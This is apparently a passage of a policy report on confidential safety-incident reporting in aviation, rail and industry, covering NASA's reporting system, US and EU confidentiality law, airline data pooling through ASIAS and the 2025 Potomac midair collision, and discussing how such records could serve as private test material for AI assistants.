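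Until 1979, one report extended the waiver to everyone involved in the event. The FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, complained that this had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977. He also said that an airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He proposed ending the waiver, and pilots' groups warned that reports would stop coming in. The compromise limited the waiver to the person who files the report.

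NASA kept receiving reports, about 5,500 a year at the time and 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without waiving penalties, but he considered the ban on using the reports for enforcement essential. AOPA's article gives some support for the first point, since about 42 percent of reports do not involve a violation and those reporters had no penalty to avoid.

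Reporters also want to see that someone has read what they wrote. Reynard expected most people to stop reporting if they saw no results. In his time, NASA returned the strip with a thank-you letter, new blank forms and the latest issue of *CALLBACK*, a newsletter of lessons from reports. *CALLBACK* now gets more than 1.5 million reads a year.

NASA estimates in its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the federal budget office, that it may receive up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year. Airlines forward about 107,000 of these from their own reporting programmes, and individuals send the rest directly. NASA destroys the originals, but this protects most reporters only in part, because the airline may still have its own copy. After its 2006 crash, Comair had to hand over reports from its own programme to lawyers.

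The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report. Connell said in 2018 that funding had been flat since 1997, which may help explain why so few reports receive a full analysis.

### Copies on the railways and at sea

NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for American railways, under a 2010 agreement with the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). It expects about 4,000 reports a year. Processing them costs about $3 million, or about $750 per report.

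Workers can take part in the rail scheme only if their railroad has an agreement with the FRA, whereas a pilot can report to NASA without the airline's approval. The agreements can protect workers from discipline by their employer as well as from federal penalties, so a railroad that joins gives up some of its power to punish them. Amtrak and commuter railroads have been the main participants, while the largest freight railroads stayed out for years. They pledged to join after a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, and Norfolk Southern and BNSF then began limited trials.

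Evaluators working for the FRA reported that the early sites had fewer incidents of some kinds and better relations between managers and workers. The railroads at those sites had volunteered, so their managers may have been more willing to change than most.

Britain's rail scheme, CIRAS, started in Scotland in 1996 and went nationwide after the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash. Its staff remove the reporter's identity, send the concern to the company responsible and pass the company's answer back to the reporter. CIRAS can keep names secret but cannot grant immunity. The British charity CHIRP, which has taken aviation reports since 1982, added a scheme for ships in 2003 that also relies on secrecy. Immunity would be hard to arrange at sea because a ship's owner, flag and crew may all come from different countries. The maritime scheme has lasted, but it receives only a tiny fraction of the number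 of reports that NASA does.

Oil refineries are more like railroads than airlines in this respect, because refinery operators mainly fear their employer. A neutral body for refineries would probably need each company to sign an agreement, and the companies with the most to hide could refuse.

### What the reports leave out

An ASRS report contains what one person remembers and is willing to write down. The FAA warns users of the database that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. Some reporters also play down their own part in an incident. NASA's analysts may not check a report with anyone else.

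The replies to NASA's alerts give some idea of how often reports are wrong. NASA issued 2,100 alerts between 2007 and 2016 and received 887 replies. Recipients disputed the facts in 21 percent of the replies. In another 33 percent, they had taken or started action because of the alert. The organisations that replied may not be typical, and some had an interest in denying a problem, but an evaluator still should not assume that a report is accurate.

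The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often something happens. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel. That 39 percent drop is not evidence that flying became safer. The FAA advises against using the reports to work out trends. The system excludes accidents altogether.

The reports also lack flight data. A pilot can describe an event without asking the airline's lawyers, but the flight recorder and maintenance files belong to the airline. Airlines pool some of that data through a separate programme. An operator at Toledo could likewise have told a neutral body that two gauges disagreed, but could not have handed over the alarm log. An evaluator who needs the log still has to persuade the company to share it.

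### Using the reports to test AI

ASRS reports are good material for testing an AI assistant's judgement because they describe ordinary confusion in the words of the people involved, and many also describe a recovery. An evaluator could stop Accascina's story just after the garbled radio call and ask the assistant what the pilot should do. A good answer would be to stay outside the airspace and ask the controller to repeat the instruction.

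ASRS reports are less useful for testing diagnosis, because nobody has investigated most of them. The NTSB's accident records include an official probable cause. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) used 7,207 of the NTSB's narratives and withheld that finding from the model. ASRS records have only the analysts' codes and comments in place of a probable cause, so an evaluator would have to ask experts for reference answers.

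Contamination is the bigger problem, because any large model has probably been trained on many of the reports. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* lets anyone download up to 10,000 records at a time. Researchers have also been applying language models to the reports for years, and *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety* (2025), a review, cites a question-answering system built on them in 2020.

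Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, show how this can weaken a result. They used the reports to help AI models invent hazards that safety analysts might not have considered. The user picks an outcome, such as a declared emergency. The model chooses contributing factors, such as weather, phase of flight and failed component, and writes a matching story. The team sampled 10,000 reports, discarded 36 that had no recorded outcome, and set aside 1,993 for testing. They tried three small models, with and without example reports in the prompt and with and without further training.

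The best overall setup was Llama-3.1-8B with three example reports and no further training, though 13 percent of its attempts were invalid, for example because they had the wrong outcome. To measure realism, the team compared the factors in each invented event with those in the most similar of the reports it had set aside. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), the average distance was 0.54, against 0.80 without the examples. Older methods that choose factors without writing a story did about as well. When one of those methods chose the factors and the language model wrote only the story, all the events were valid.

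An evaluator could use this approach to produce scenarios with little effort, but the measure of realism cannot distinguish a plausible new hazard from an old one that the model remembers. Mascia and colleagues kept the test reports out of the prompts and the further training, but the reports came from a public database, so the models may already have been trained on them. A model that reproduced one would score very well. The team does not discuss this possibility. Their prompt also asked for a description of a plane crash, although the ASRS excludes accidents. Experts would still have to write the reference answers for the generated scenarios.

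### Could NASA hold some reports back?

About 93 percent of reports are never added to the public database. NASA probably cannot offer an archive of them, because it destroys the originals and keeps only broad details of each report, such as the month, location, aircraft model and type of event.

NASA could instead set aside a random sample of each year's incoming reports, process them as usual, and publish them only after an evaluator had used them once. A sample of 500 would be enough for a fairly precise score. If NASA publishes 7 percent of 126,000 reports a year, or about 8,800, processing another 500 would add little work. A random sample would also include the dull reports that analysts tend to pass over.

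The best time to write the test item is during the telephone call, when the analyst can still ask the reporter what they knew at each moment and what else they considered. NASA's analysts also have the experience to write reference answers. If each item took four hours, 500 items would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

Secrecy is easier for these reports than for a refinery's records. NASA would publish them eventually, so if the developer of a hosted model kept them, it would spoil them as test items but expose nobody further. However, airlines have their own copies, and an airline that builds its own assistant may train it on its pilots' reports, including some in NASA's sample. NASA would have to leave out that airline's reports before removing the company names, because afterwards nobody could tell which ones they were.

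Pilots would also have to accept the idea. When NASA asked for public comments on its reporting systems in 2025, one person suggested using language models to summarise reports. Another warned that automated processing would probably harm safety if it could not guarantee anonymity. NASA already consults an advisory committee of aviation groups before it changes the system, and could ask the committee to approve the rules for testing. The rules should include a date for publishing the test reports, since NASA has previously withheld safety information from a survey of pilots.

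## The laws that keep reported incidents confidential

No American rule keeps incident records from the press, courts and enforcement offices in every industry. Protection depends on who collected the record, what they promised, and sometimes whether the company had to hand it over. NASA protects pilots partly by destroying the reports they send, but a custodian that wants to test AI on full incident records has to keep them, so it needs legal protection for them.

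### Records collected for statistics

The strictest American rule is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in a law signed in January 2019. It covers information that a federal agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality and only for statistical purposes. The agency may not disclose that information in identifiable form for any non-statistical use without the respondent's consent. The U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection* makes it a felony for an official or agent to deliberately break this rule, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

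The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency* rule out most of the uses that companies fear. The agency may not use the data for regulation, law enforcement or court proceedings that affect a particular respondent, or release it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Data also counts as identifiable if someone could reasonably work out the respondent's identity indirectly, so deleting a refinery's name would not be enough if the piping layout identified the site.

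An agency can still let outsiders work with the data by appointing researchers, contractors and contractors' employees as its agents, if they agree in writing to obey the law and work under the agency's control. It could appoint an independent evaluator this way. SafeOCS, the offshore near-miss scheme, collects its reports under CIPSEA, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SafeOCS* (2015). But the law binds only the agency and its agents, so a litigant can still ask the company for its copy of a report.

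### Safety data that airlines volunteer

Aviation has a separate rule, Part 193 of the FAA's regulations, which carries out a 1996 statute. Before the rule, airlines that analysed data from their flight recorders let the FAA inspect the results on their premises but not take them away. According to the FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), the airlines feared that FOIA would then apply. News organisations were among those who commented on the proposed rule, and one commenter called it paternalistic to withhold data because the public might misread it. The FAA replied that the industry, not the agency, had this worry, and that without protection it would not receive the data.

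The FAA must issue an order for each programme before this protection applies. To do so, it must find that companies supply the information voluntarily, that the information concerns safety or security and helps the FAA do its job, that disclosure would discourage companies from supplying it, and that secrecy is consistent with the agency's duties. In August 2025, for example, the FAA (2025) proposed an order for information from the US Aviation Safety Team. Once an order is in force, the agency refuses FOIA requests for the data and shares it only with federal agencies that promise in writing to protect it.

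The FAA may still disclose protected information to correct a hazard that persists, to support a criminal case or to deal with a threat to civil aviation. It may also publish de-identified summaries to explain a new rule, and a court can order it to release the data. Part 193 does not limit the FAA's own use of the data for enforcement. Each programme must settle that separately, as NASA's reporting system does. Part 193 also sets no penalty for an official who breaks the rule.

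Part 193's definition of "disclose" covers release to anyone other than a federal agency, so giving reports to a private evaluator would count as disclosure even if the evaluator kept them secret. The FAA could list AI testing as a permitted disclosure in a programme's order, but it would first have to find that withholding the data from the evaluator was inconsistent with the FAA's safety responsibilities. Changing an existing order would usually require public notice and comment.

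Congress has made such an arrangement easier to imagine. Since May 2024, the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* has also bound any "third party" that receives data from the FAA. Congress also told the FAA to review and update Part 193 by November 2024. In June 2026, the main section of Part 193, the Code of Federal Regulations' *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected*, still had its 2001 wording, which doesn't mention third parties.

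The amendment probably would not have helped Comair, which had to give its employees' reports to lawyers after the 2006 crash. The 2024 wording covers those who receive data from the FAA, and Comair already had its own reports. The FAA had filed a brief against disclosure, according to Insurance Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008). The court reasoned that the statute was meant to prevent release to the general public, which did not include litigants under a confidentiality order. Holland & Knight report that the court told Comair to take its policy arguments to the FAA or Congress.

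De-identification can weaken the protection too. A separate section of the U.S. Code bars the FAA from releasing several kinds of safety data under FOIA, including material from the safety management systems that airlines must run, but the bar does not apply to de-identified information. If the FAA prepared de-identified test items, anyone could obtain them under FOIA, including the developer of the assistant under test, unless a Part 193 order or another exemption covered them.

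### What counts as a confidential business record

Where no special statute applies, companies that give records to a federal agency rely mainly on FOIA's Exemption 4. It lets the agency withhold trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, provides for dismissal and up to a year in prison for a federal employee who discloses such information without legal authority. Neither law prevents the agency from using a record against the company that supplied it, and Exemption 4 does not protect the record from a subpoena.

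Exemption 4 does not define "confidential". From 1974, courts generally followed a test from the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. A record was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of whoever supplied it. Incident records did not fit this test well, because an account of a stuck valve may embarrass a company without helping its competitors.

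*Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) changed the test for withholding records that companies volunteer to the government. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which wrote reports on events at their plants. It gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the commission not release them without the institute's consent. In 1984 an anti-nuclear group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

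The group argued that the NRC had the power to demand the reports, so the industry should not gain secrecy by volunteering them. The full D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that volunteered commercial information is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. It kept the older test for information the government requires. The majority said FOIA does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way would make the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented.

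The majority's rule encourages frank reporting, but it also lets an agency and an industry keep safety problems from the public by agreeing that reporting is voluntary.

The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from food stamps. A trial court found that releasing the figures would not cause substantial competitive harm, and the shops' trade association appealed. The Supreme Court rejected the harm test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is necessary. Three justices, including Ginsburg, would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

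The decision helps a company that wants to share incident records with a federal evaluator, since the company no longer has to prove that a rival would profit from them. The company should get the promise of privacy in writing, because a court may later decide that the promise matters. A 2016 amendment to FOIA also requires agencies to foresee harm from releasing a record before they withhold it, and courts have disagreed about how much this requirement adds to Exemption 4.

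### Europe's rule for aviation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers more people than any of the American rules. It protects both mandatory and voluntary reports. It binds national authorities, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), and the airlines and other organisations that hold reports. They may not use or release the information to assign blame or liability, or for any purpose other than maintaining or improving aviation safety. Each member country sets its own penalties for breaches.

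Regulators can still see the reports, but the rule gives the people who file them some protection from punishment. According to EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation*, authorities must send each occurrence to a shared European database within 30 days, and safety regulators and accident investigators have full online access to it. Countries must generally not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learned about only from a report, but this protection does not cover wilful misconduct or the most serious negligence.

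In 2018 the Dutch broadcaster RTL asked its government for information connected with Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, a case of great public interest. A missile had destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The government refused. In January 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that the confidentiality was justified and proportionate, according to its *Disaster involving flight MH17* (2024). Laboratories and universities engaged in aviation safety research are among the bodies that may apply for data from the European database, so an evaluator may have a better claim to it than a journalist.

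| Rule | Does it keep a record from the press? | From a civil court? | From an enforcement office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPSEA | Yes | Yes, for the agency's copy | Yes |
| Part 193 | Yes, with listed exceptions | Only until a judge orders release | Only if the programme's own policy does |
| FOIA Exemption 4 | Yes, if the company keeps it private | No | No |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Yes | Yes, where the aim is to assign liability | No, but it limits punishment |

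### How secrecy failed at NASA

NASA's voluntary reporting system cannot show how often incidents happen, so in the late 1990s the agency began a survey to measure this. For the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), interviewers telephoned a sample of pilots and asked how many bird strikes, near collisions and similar events they had experienced in a recent period, usually 60 days. Between April 2001 and December 2004 they interviewed 29,882 pilots, of whom 25,105 flew for airlines, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). NASA promised the pilots confidentiality.

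Some early figures were higher than those in other databases. In December 2002 the project team estimated that about 909 flights a year landed without clearance from the tower, while the voluntary system had recorded 530 in the previous year. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008) reports that the FAA doubted the method, and that in August 2003 the two agencies agreed to release nothing until working groups had reviewed the results. The groups met twice and could not agree on whether the data was valid. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by Congress's audit office, points out that the groups never had access to the raw answers. NASA stopped interviewing, and in January 2007 it handed a web version of the survey to the pilots' union. By the end of that financial year NASA had spent $11.23 million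 on NAOMS.

The Associated Press requested the data under FOIA. NASA refused, partly on the ground that release "could materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," the airlines and other aviation companies whose pilots had taken part. The AP published the story on 22 October 2007. Nine days later NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, had to explain the refusal to a House committee and promised to publish the data. NASA released a redacted version on 31 December.

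NASA had a better reason for caution than the one it gave. Pilots who answered its survey did not have the immunity given to those who report to its voluntary system, and NASA worried that someone might identify them or their airlines. But nobody had planned for release, and the hurried redaction ruined much of the data. Grouping the answers by year, for example, hid seasonal patterns and blurred the effect of sudden rule changes. The team's own analysis of the unredacted data had shown a clear change after the attacks of 11 September 2001 in how often pilots left the cockpit to deal with disruptive passengers.

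The official reviewers disagreed about how good the survey was. GAO found that NASA had planned and designed it by accepted principles and called it a successful proof of concept, although the sample may not have represented airline pilots well and nobody had fully analysed the answers. The National Research Council found that many pilots gave implausibly high figures for hours flown or events seen, and that some questions asked for things a pilot could not know without a later investigation, such as where smoke had come from. It concluded that nobody should use the public data to calculate rates or trends, though it had only the redacted version to judge from.

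Secrecy therefore probably did not hide a reliable and alarming finding, but it kept outside statisticians from spotting the faults during the interviews, when NASA could still have fixed them. GAO noted that other agencies had ways to release sensitive data to suitable researchers. CIPSEA came into force while the survey was running, and NASA could perhaps have collected the later interviews under a statistical pledge and appointed researchers as agents. An agency that tests AI on incident records should decide who will see the full data before it collects any. It should also commit to publishing the scores, because withholding a poor score to protect a vendor's sales would look much like NASA's refusal.

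### Is testing an AI product a permitted use?

A custodian may be able to keep records secret and still have no right to test AI on them. For example, companies might report near misses to a statistical agency under CIPSEA for statistical purposes only, and that law does not mention AI testing.

The argument for allowing the test is that it fits the definition of a statistical purpose, which is to describe, estimate or analyze the characteristics of groups without identifying their members. The evaluator estimates how often an assistant is right about a group of incidents, and the result identifies none of the companies that reported them. The law mainly forbids uses that affect a particular respondent, and an AI vendor is usually not a respondent. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2017) also lists "evaluation" among statistical purposes.

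On the other hand, the score of 78 percent describes the assistant, and the incidents are only used to measure it. Statistical activities under CIPSEA concern the economy, society or the natural environment, or groups within them, and one vendor's software is hardly a group. The National Academies' guide excludes any interest in an individual economic unit, and a buyer comparing two products has that interest. Companies that gave up their records for statistics might also feel misled, and a voluntary scheme needs their goodwill.

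The objections are persuasive against a published score that names a product. They are much weaker against a study of AI assistants in general, such as one that measures how often current models misjudge a tank's level when two gauges disagree, though a refinery choosing a product would learn less from it. The case for a named score is weakest when the vendor also reports incidents, as an oilfield services company might, because the score would then affect the business of an identifiable respondent.

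Getting companies' consent would avoid most of the legal argument. CIPSEA allows disclosure for another purpose if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids it. An agency could ask for consent to AI testing on its reporting form and write to companies that have already reported. Some would refuse, and their incidents might differ from the rest, so the evaluator should publish how many refused. The White House budget office, which oversees how agencies interpret CIPSEA, could also settle the legal question by issuing guidance.

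A rule that the data be used only for safety is easier to satisfy. An assistant that gives mechanics bad advice endangers aircraft, so testing it before an airline relies on it plausibly counts as "maintaining or improving" safety under the European rule. The vendor's profit need not change that, since airlines and manufacturers also make money from operating safely. A test run mainly to produce a figure for an advertisement would be harder to defend, even if the test were identical.

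The answer changes if the developer learns from the results. A developer that trains on the records is using them to build a product. CIPSEA allows the development of methods only to support statistical work, which doesn't include advising a control room. The trained model might also repeat details that identify a plant, which would break the rule against disclosure. If the law limits the records to safety purposes, the developer could reply that a better assistant makes flying safer. But it would also gain an advantage over rivals from reports that people filed for everyone's benefit, and the custodian could no longer control where the information went.

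A developer learns something even from a bare score, so the limits on attempts and feedback that keep a private test useful over time would also keep the exercise close to measurement. If the custodian wants to warn the developer about a dangerous fault, it could describe the type of error without disclosing the incident that revealed it. For example, it could say that the assistant trusts a pressure-based gauge after the liquid's density has changed.

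Testing a hosted model creates a confidentiality problem even before there are any scores, because the test items are sent to the developer's computers. Under CIPSEA, the developer's staff who could read the items would probably have to become agents of the agency, under its supervision and liable to prosecution. Few developers would welcome that, and the agency might not want to supervise them.

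### Sharing between competitors

Companies that pool incident records also have to consider competition law. American courts usually judge exchanges of information case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. For years many companies relied on guidance that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission wrote for health care. It treated an exchange as safe if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five companies, none contributing more than a quarter. Both agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023. Meeting these conditions still reduces the legal risk, but it no longer guarantees that the agencies will treat an exchange as safe.

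An AI test can easily meet most of these requirements, since the custodian can return scores while keeping each company's records from the others. The greater legal risk is that several refineries might afterwards agree not to buy an assistant that had done badly, and its vendor could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Each company should read the results and decide for itself whether to buy.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also lets companies limit the damages they could owe. If partners in a joint research venture notify the government, they pay only actual damages if they lose a competition case, instead of the usual triple damages. The act covers some joint testing and exchanges of research information, but it is uncertain whether it covers tests of a product that the partners only plan to buy.

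Cybersecurity information has much stronger legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack if they follow the act's rules. It also exempts such sharing between companies from federal competition law, keeps what they give the government out of FOIA releases, and restricts regulators from using it against them. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

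The act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for less than three months. A further extension was due to run out on 30 September 2026, so a company would need to confirm that the protection is still in force before relying on it. The act would not cover the Toledo records anyway, because nobody had attacked the refinery. Congress could write a similar law for industrial near misses, but families like those of the Comair passengers would have reason to oppose any version that kept a company's own records out of court.

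## Pooling airline data with a trusted third party

American airlines have pooled confidential safety records since 2007 in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The pool combines crew members' reports with flight-recorder data, which NASA's reporting system lacks, so it could supply much richer test items. But the airlines shared their records under strict conditions that were not written with AI testing in mind.

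ASIAS grew out of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between the FAA and the industry that studies the causes of accidents and agrees on voluntary fixes. Edward Walsh, who manages ASIAS at its operator, MITRE, says the safety team cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 83 percent in its first ten years. With fewer accidents to study, the partners needed a way to find problems before they caused accidents.

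### What the airlines agreed to

Each airline signs a memorandum of understanding with MITRE, a non-profit company that runs an aviation research centre for the FAA. The memorandum covers how MITRE may collect, store, use and pass on the data. MITRE is the custodian of the data, but the airline still owns it, and no other participant can look at it directly. In a report to Congress, the FAA (2020) said that airlines were unwilling to share sensitive data until there were rules for protecting and de-identifying it. MITRE offered a neutral site where the data would be safe from disclosure and, according to ASIAS, has no commercial interest in the records.

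A joint board decides what MITRE may do with the pooled data. For most of the programme's life this was the ASIAS Executive Board, which had to approve every study and drew its members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour unions. In 2024 ASIAS became part of the US Aerospace Safety Team, which evolved from the board and has one chair from industry and one from the FAA.

Under the programme's principles, participants may use the data only to find, monitor and reduce system-wide safety problems, and nobody may use it to punish. Airlines take part voluntarily, MITRE de-identifies the data, and every participant can learn how the programme is using it. The ban on punishment is credible mainly because the FAA's inspectors cannot see the confidential records. But the ban covers only the pooled copy of the data, and a court can still order an airline to hand over its own copy.

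### What goes in and what comes out

The reports come mostly from the Aviation Safety Action Program, the voluntary scheme that Comair's employees used. It protects employees who file reports from punishment by the airline or the FAA. At PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, a committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews the reports, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's report on a crash near Washington in January 2025.

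The flight data comes from Flight Operational Quality Assurance programmes, in which airlines routinely download and analyse readings from their aircraft. Unlike pilots' reports, the recordings also cover flights on which nobody noticed a problem.

Airlines remove the names of the crew and the company before they send any data, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. MITRE then removes details such as the aircraft's tail number, and encrypts and removes anything else that would identify a flight before combining records from different sources. Presumably each flight gets the same code in every source, so that MITRE can match the records without a flight number.

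To build a joined record of each flight, MITRE links the radar tracks from departure, cruise and arrival into one path, then attaches the flight-recorder data, the crew's report, any report from a controller, the weather and sometimes the radio recordings. Airlines agreed to this only in 2015, eight years after the programme began. A working prototype followed in 2017, but staff still merged the sources by hand.

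The programme mostly releases aggregate data. An airline can log in to a website and compare its own figures with a de-identified industry average. The board also commissions studies, whose findings go to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and similar groups. One early study looked at unnecessary terrain warnings in Northern California and helped identify other places with the same problem. In 2022 the programme's analysis helped persuade the FAA and the industry to change an approach to Denver's airport, where planes landing on parallel runways had been setting off collision alerts.

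These results are useful, but there were few in the early years. By January 2013, ASIAS had completed seven in-depth studies. Five of the 76 safety measures that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team had identified since 2007 resulted from confidential ASIAS data.

### Why joined records make better tests

The NTSB quotes a report that a pilot filed with NASA in April 2024. While landing at Reagan National Airport, the crew got an alert about a helicopter roughly 300 feet below them. They never saw it, and the controller had not mentioned it. An evaluator with only this report could not check whether the helicopter was really 300 feet below.

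A joined record could settle that. Radar would give the helicopter's path, the flight recorder would show when the alert sounded and how the crew responded, and the radio recording would show what the controller knew. The evaluator could cut off all three records at the same second, which is much harder to do with an account written afterwards. The measurements would also provide reference answers to factual questions, such as whether the two aircraft were getting closer, without relying on anyone's opinion.

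The pool also contains records of normal operations, which an evaluator needs to test for false alarms. By 2020 it held more than 31 million flight records and 500,000 safety reports, and most of those flights were presumably uneventful.

NASA has published versions of a few of the reports, which airlines forwarded to it, so those reports are not fully confidential. MITRE already holds NASA's public database and could remove the matching reports before choosing any test items.

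### Why joined records are harder to hide

Most airliners broadcast their position, and companies sell archives of these broadcasts. Anyone with an archive can look for a flight that fits the details in a test item. Removing the tail number does little to prevent this.

Figures from the NTSB's report show how few details could identify a flight. Reagan National had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 33 an hour averaged over day and night. About half of those would be landings, and about 7 percent of planes landing towards the north use Runway 33. An item that gave the airport, the hour and that runway would therefore match about one flight on average. That would reveal the airline, which could easily work out who was flying.

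The evaluator could leave out the airport and the date and describe positions only by their distance from the runway. But someone with a large archive of flights could still search for the aircraft's pattern of changes in height and speed. Less precise figures would make the search harder, and would also spoil questions that depend on a difference of 100 feet. Before using any items, MITRE could give a sample to a skilled analyst with access to a public archive and see how many flights the analyst identifies.

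### Growth, and who could not see the data

ASIAS says seven airlines signed up at the start, in 2007, but the Inspector General counted 11 original members, only six of which still belonged in 2013. By then the program had 44 airlines, which accounted for 95 percent of flights by scheduled carriers. More than 220 operators have now signed up, including helicopter companies, business-jet operators and flying schools.

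In 2013 only 24 of the 44 member airlines supplied flight-recorder data, which covered about 41 percent of airline flights. One airline captured just 60 to 75 percent of its data each month because it had too few mechanics to download it. Mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew also filed far fewer reports than pilots did, so an evaluator testing an AI maintenance assistant would have had much less to work with.

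The Inspector General's main criticism was that the FAA's safety inspectors could not use the confidential data. Only about 70 accounts at the agency gave access to it. The auditors surveyed 893 inspectors and analysts at 26 field offices, and 475 replied. More than a third of them had never heard of ASIAS. Of those who had, 74 percent said that seeing national trends would improve their oversight of airlines. The FAA had promised to share trends with its inspectors' division in 2010, then moved the date to December 2015.

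The FAA replied that it had never intended the data to be used for checking up on airlines. That is a good reason to keep inspectors away from one airline's records, but a weaker one for withholding national trends, which don't identify anyone. An inspector who knew that one type of aircraft was having trouble nationwide could look for it at a single airline.

A follow-up by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still could not see national trends, despite the earlier promise. It also found that the FAA had no robust process for deciding which requests for analysis to handle first. The FAA agreed to fix both problems. A proposed AI test would have joined a queue with no clear order, behind studies of existing flight hazards.

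The delays also affected the programme's main goal of predicting accidents. The 2013 plan was to add predictive tools in stages up to 2018. By 2021 the FAA did not expect to finish until 2025.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342 was about to land on Runway 33 at Reagan National when an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit it over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter had been following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank. A helicopter flying directly over the bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a plane on the normal approach to Runway 33.

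The NTSB found many warning signs in existing databases. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. With controllers' reports included, the total was more than 18 a year. The collision-avoidance system on airliners also gave about 15 alerts a month telling pilots to climb or descend, counting all traffic within ten nautical miles. According to airlines' flight-recorder data, helicopters caused only 1.6 such alerts a month.

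| What the data counted near Reagan National | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 1.5 |
| Alerts to climb or descend, caused by any aircraft | Apr 2023 – Mar 2025 | 15.3 |
| Alerts to climb or descend, caused by helicopters | 2021 – 2024 | 1.6 |
| Milder alerts pointing out a nearby helicopter | 2021 – 2024 | 111 |
| Plane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 390 |
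| Plane and helicopter within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 2.2 |

Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, reported that ASIAS's initial estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones. One likely reason is that nobody had agreed on what counts as a close encounter. The last two rows of the table use the same radar data, but the count falls from 390 a month to about two when the definition uses smaller distances.

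One standard measure understated the collision risk near Reagan National. Planes there received 13.9 alerts to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. However, the collision-avoidance system suppresses these alerts close to the ground, where Route 4 crossed the approach. The system still gives milder alerts at lower heights, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record them. As a result, ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges farther away but could not detect the danger nearer the runway. This case would make a good test item, because an assistant that finds the low alert rate reassuring would miss the same danger that people missed.

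#### Sharing and acting

Some of the problems arose because organizations did not share information. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and did not ask the FAA for data. Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off alerts in airliners, and one changed its procedures as soon as it found out. PSA could see industry figures on alerts after a delay of three to six months, but it could not see the radar data on how close aircraft were coming. Neither the airline nor the pilots' union had identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport.

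The FAA's air traffic organisation had nearly all of this data but still missed the danger. One of its systems automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision, partly because they mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA also could not show that it had carried out the required annual reviews of the helicopter chart.

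The tower's own controllers recognized the danger without a database. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots, or "hotspots", on the chart, but the agency refused because its rules reserved that term for aircraft moving on the ground.

The failure to act therefore seems the more serious of the two. People who knew the airport well had pointed to the right place, and their managers turned them down. Wider sharing might still have helped, because an airline or the Army could have made the same case with figures that were harder to dismiss.

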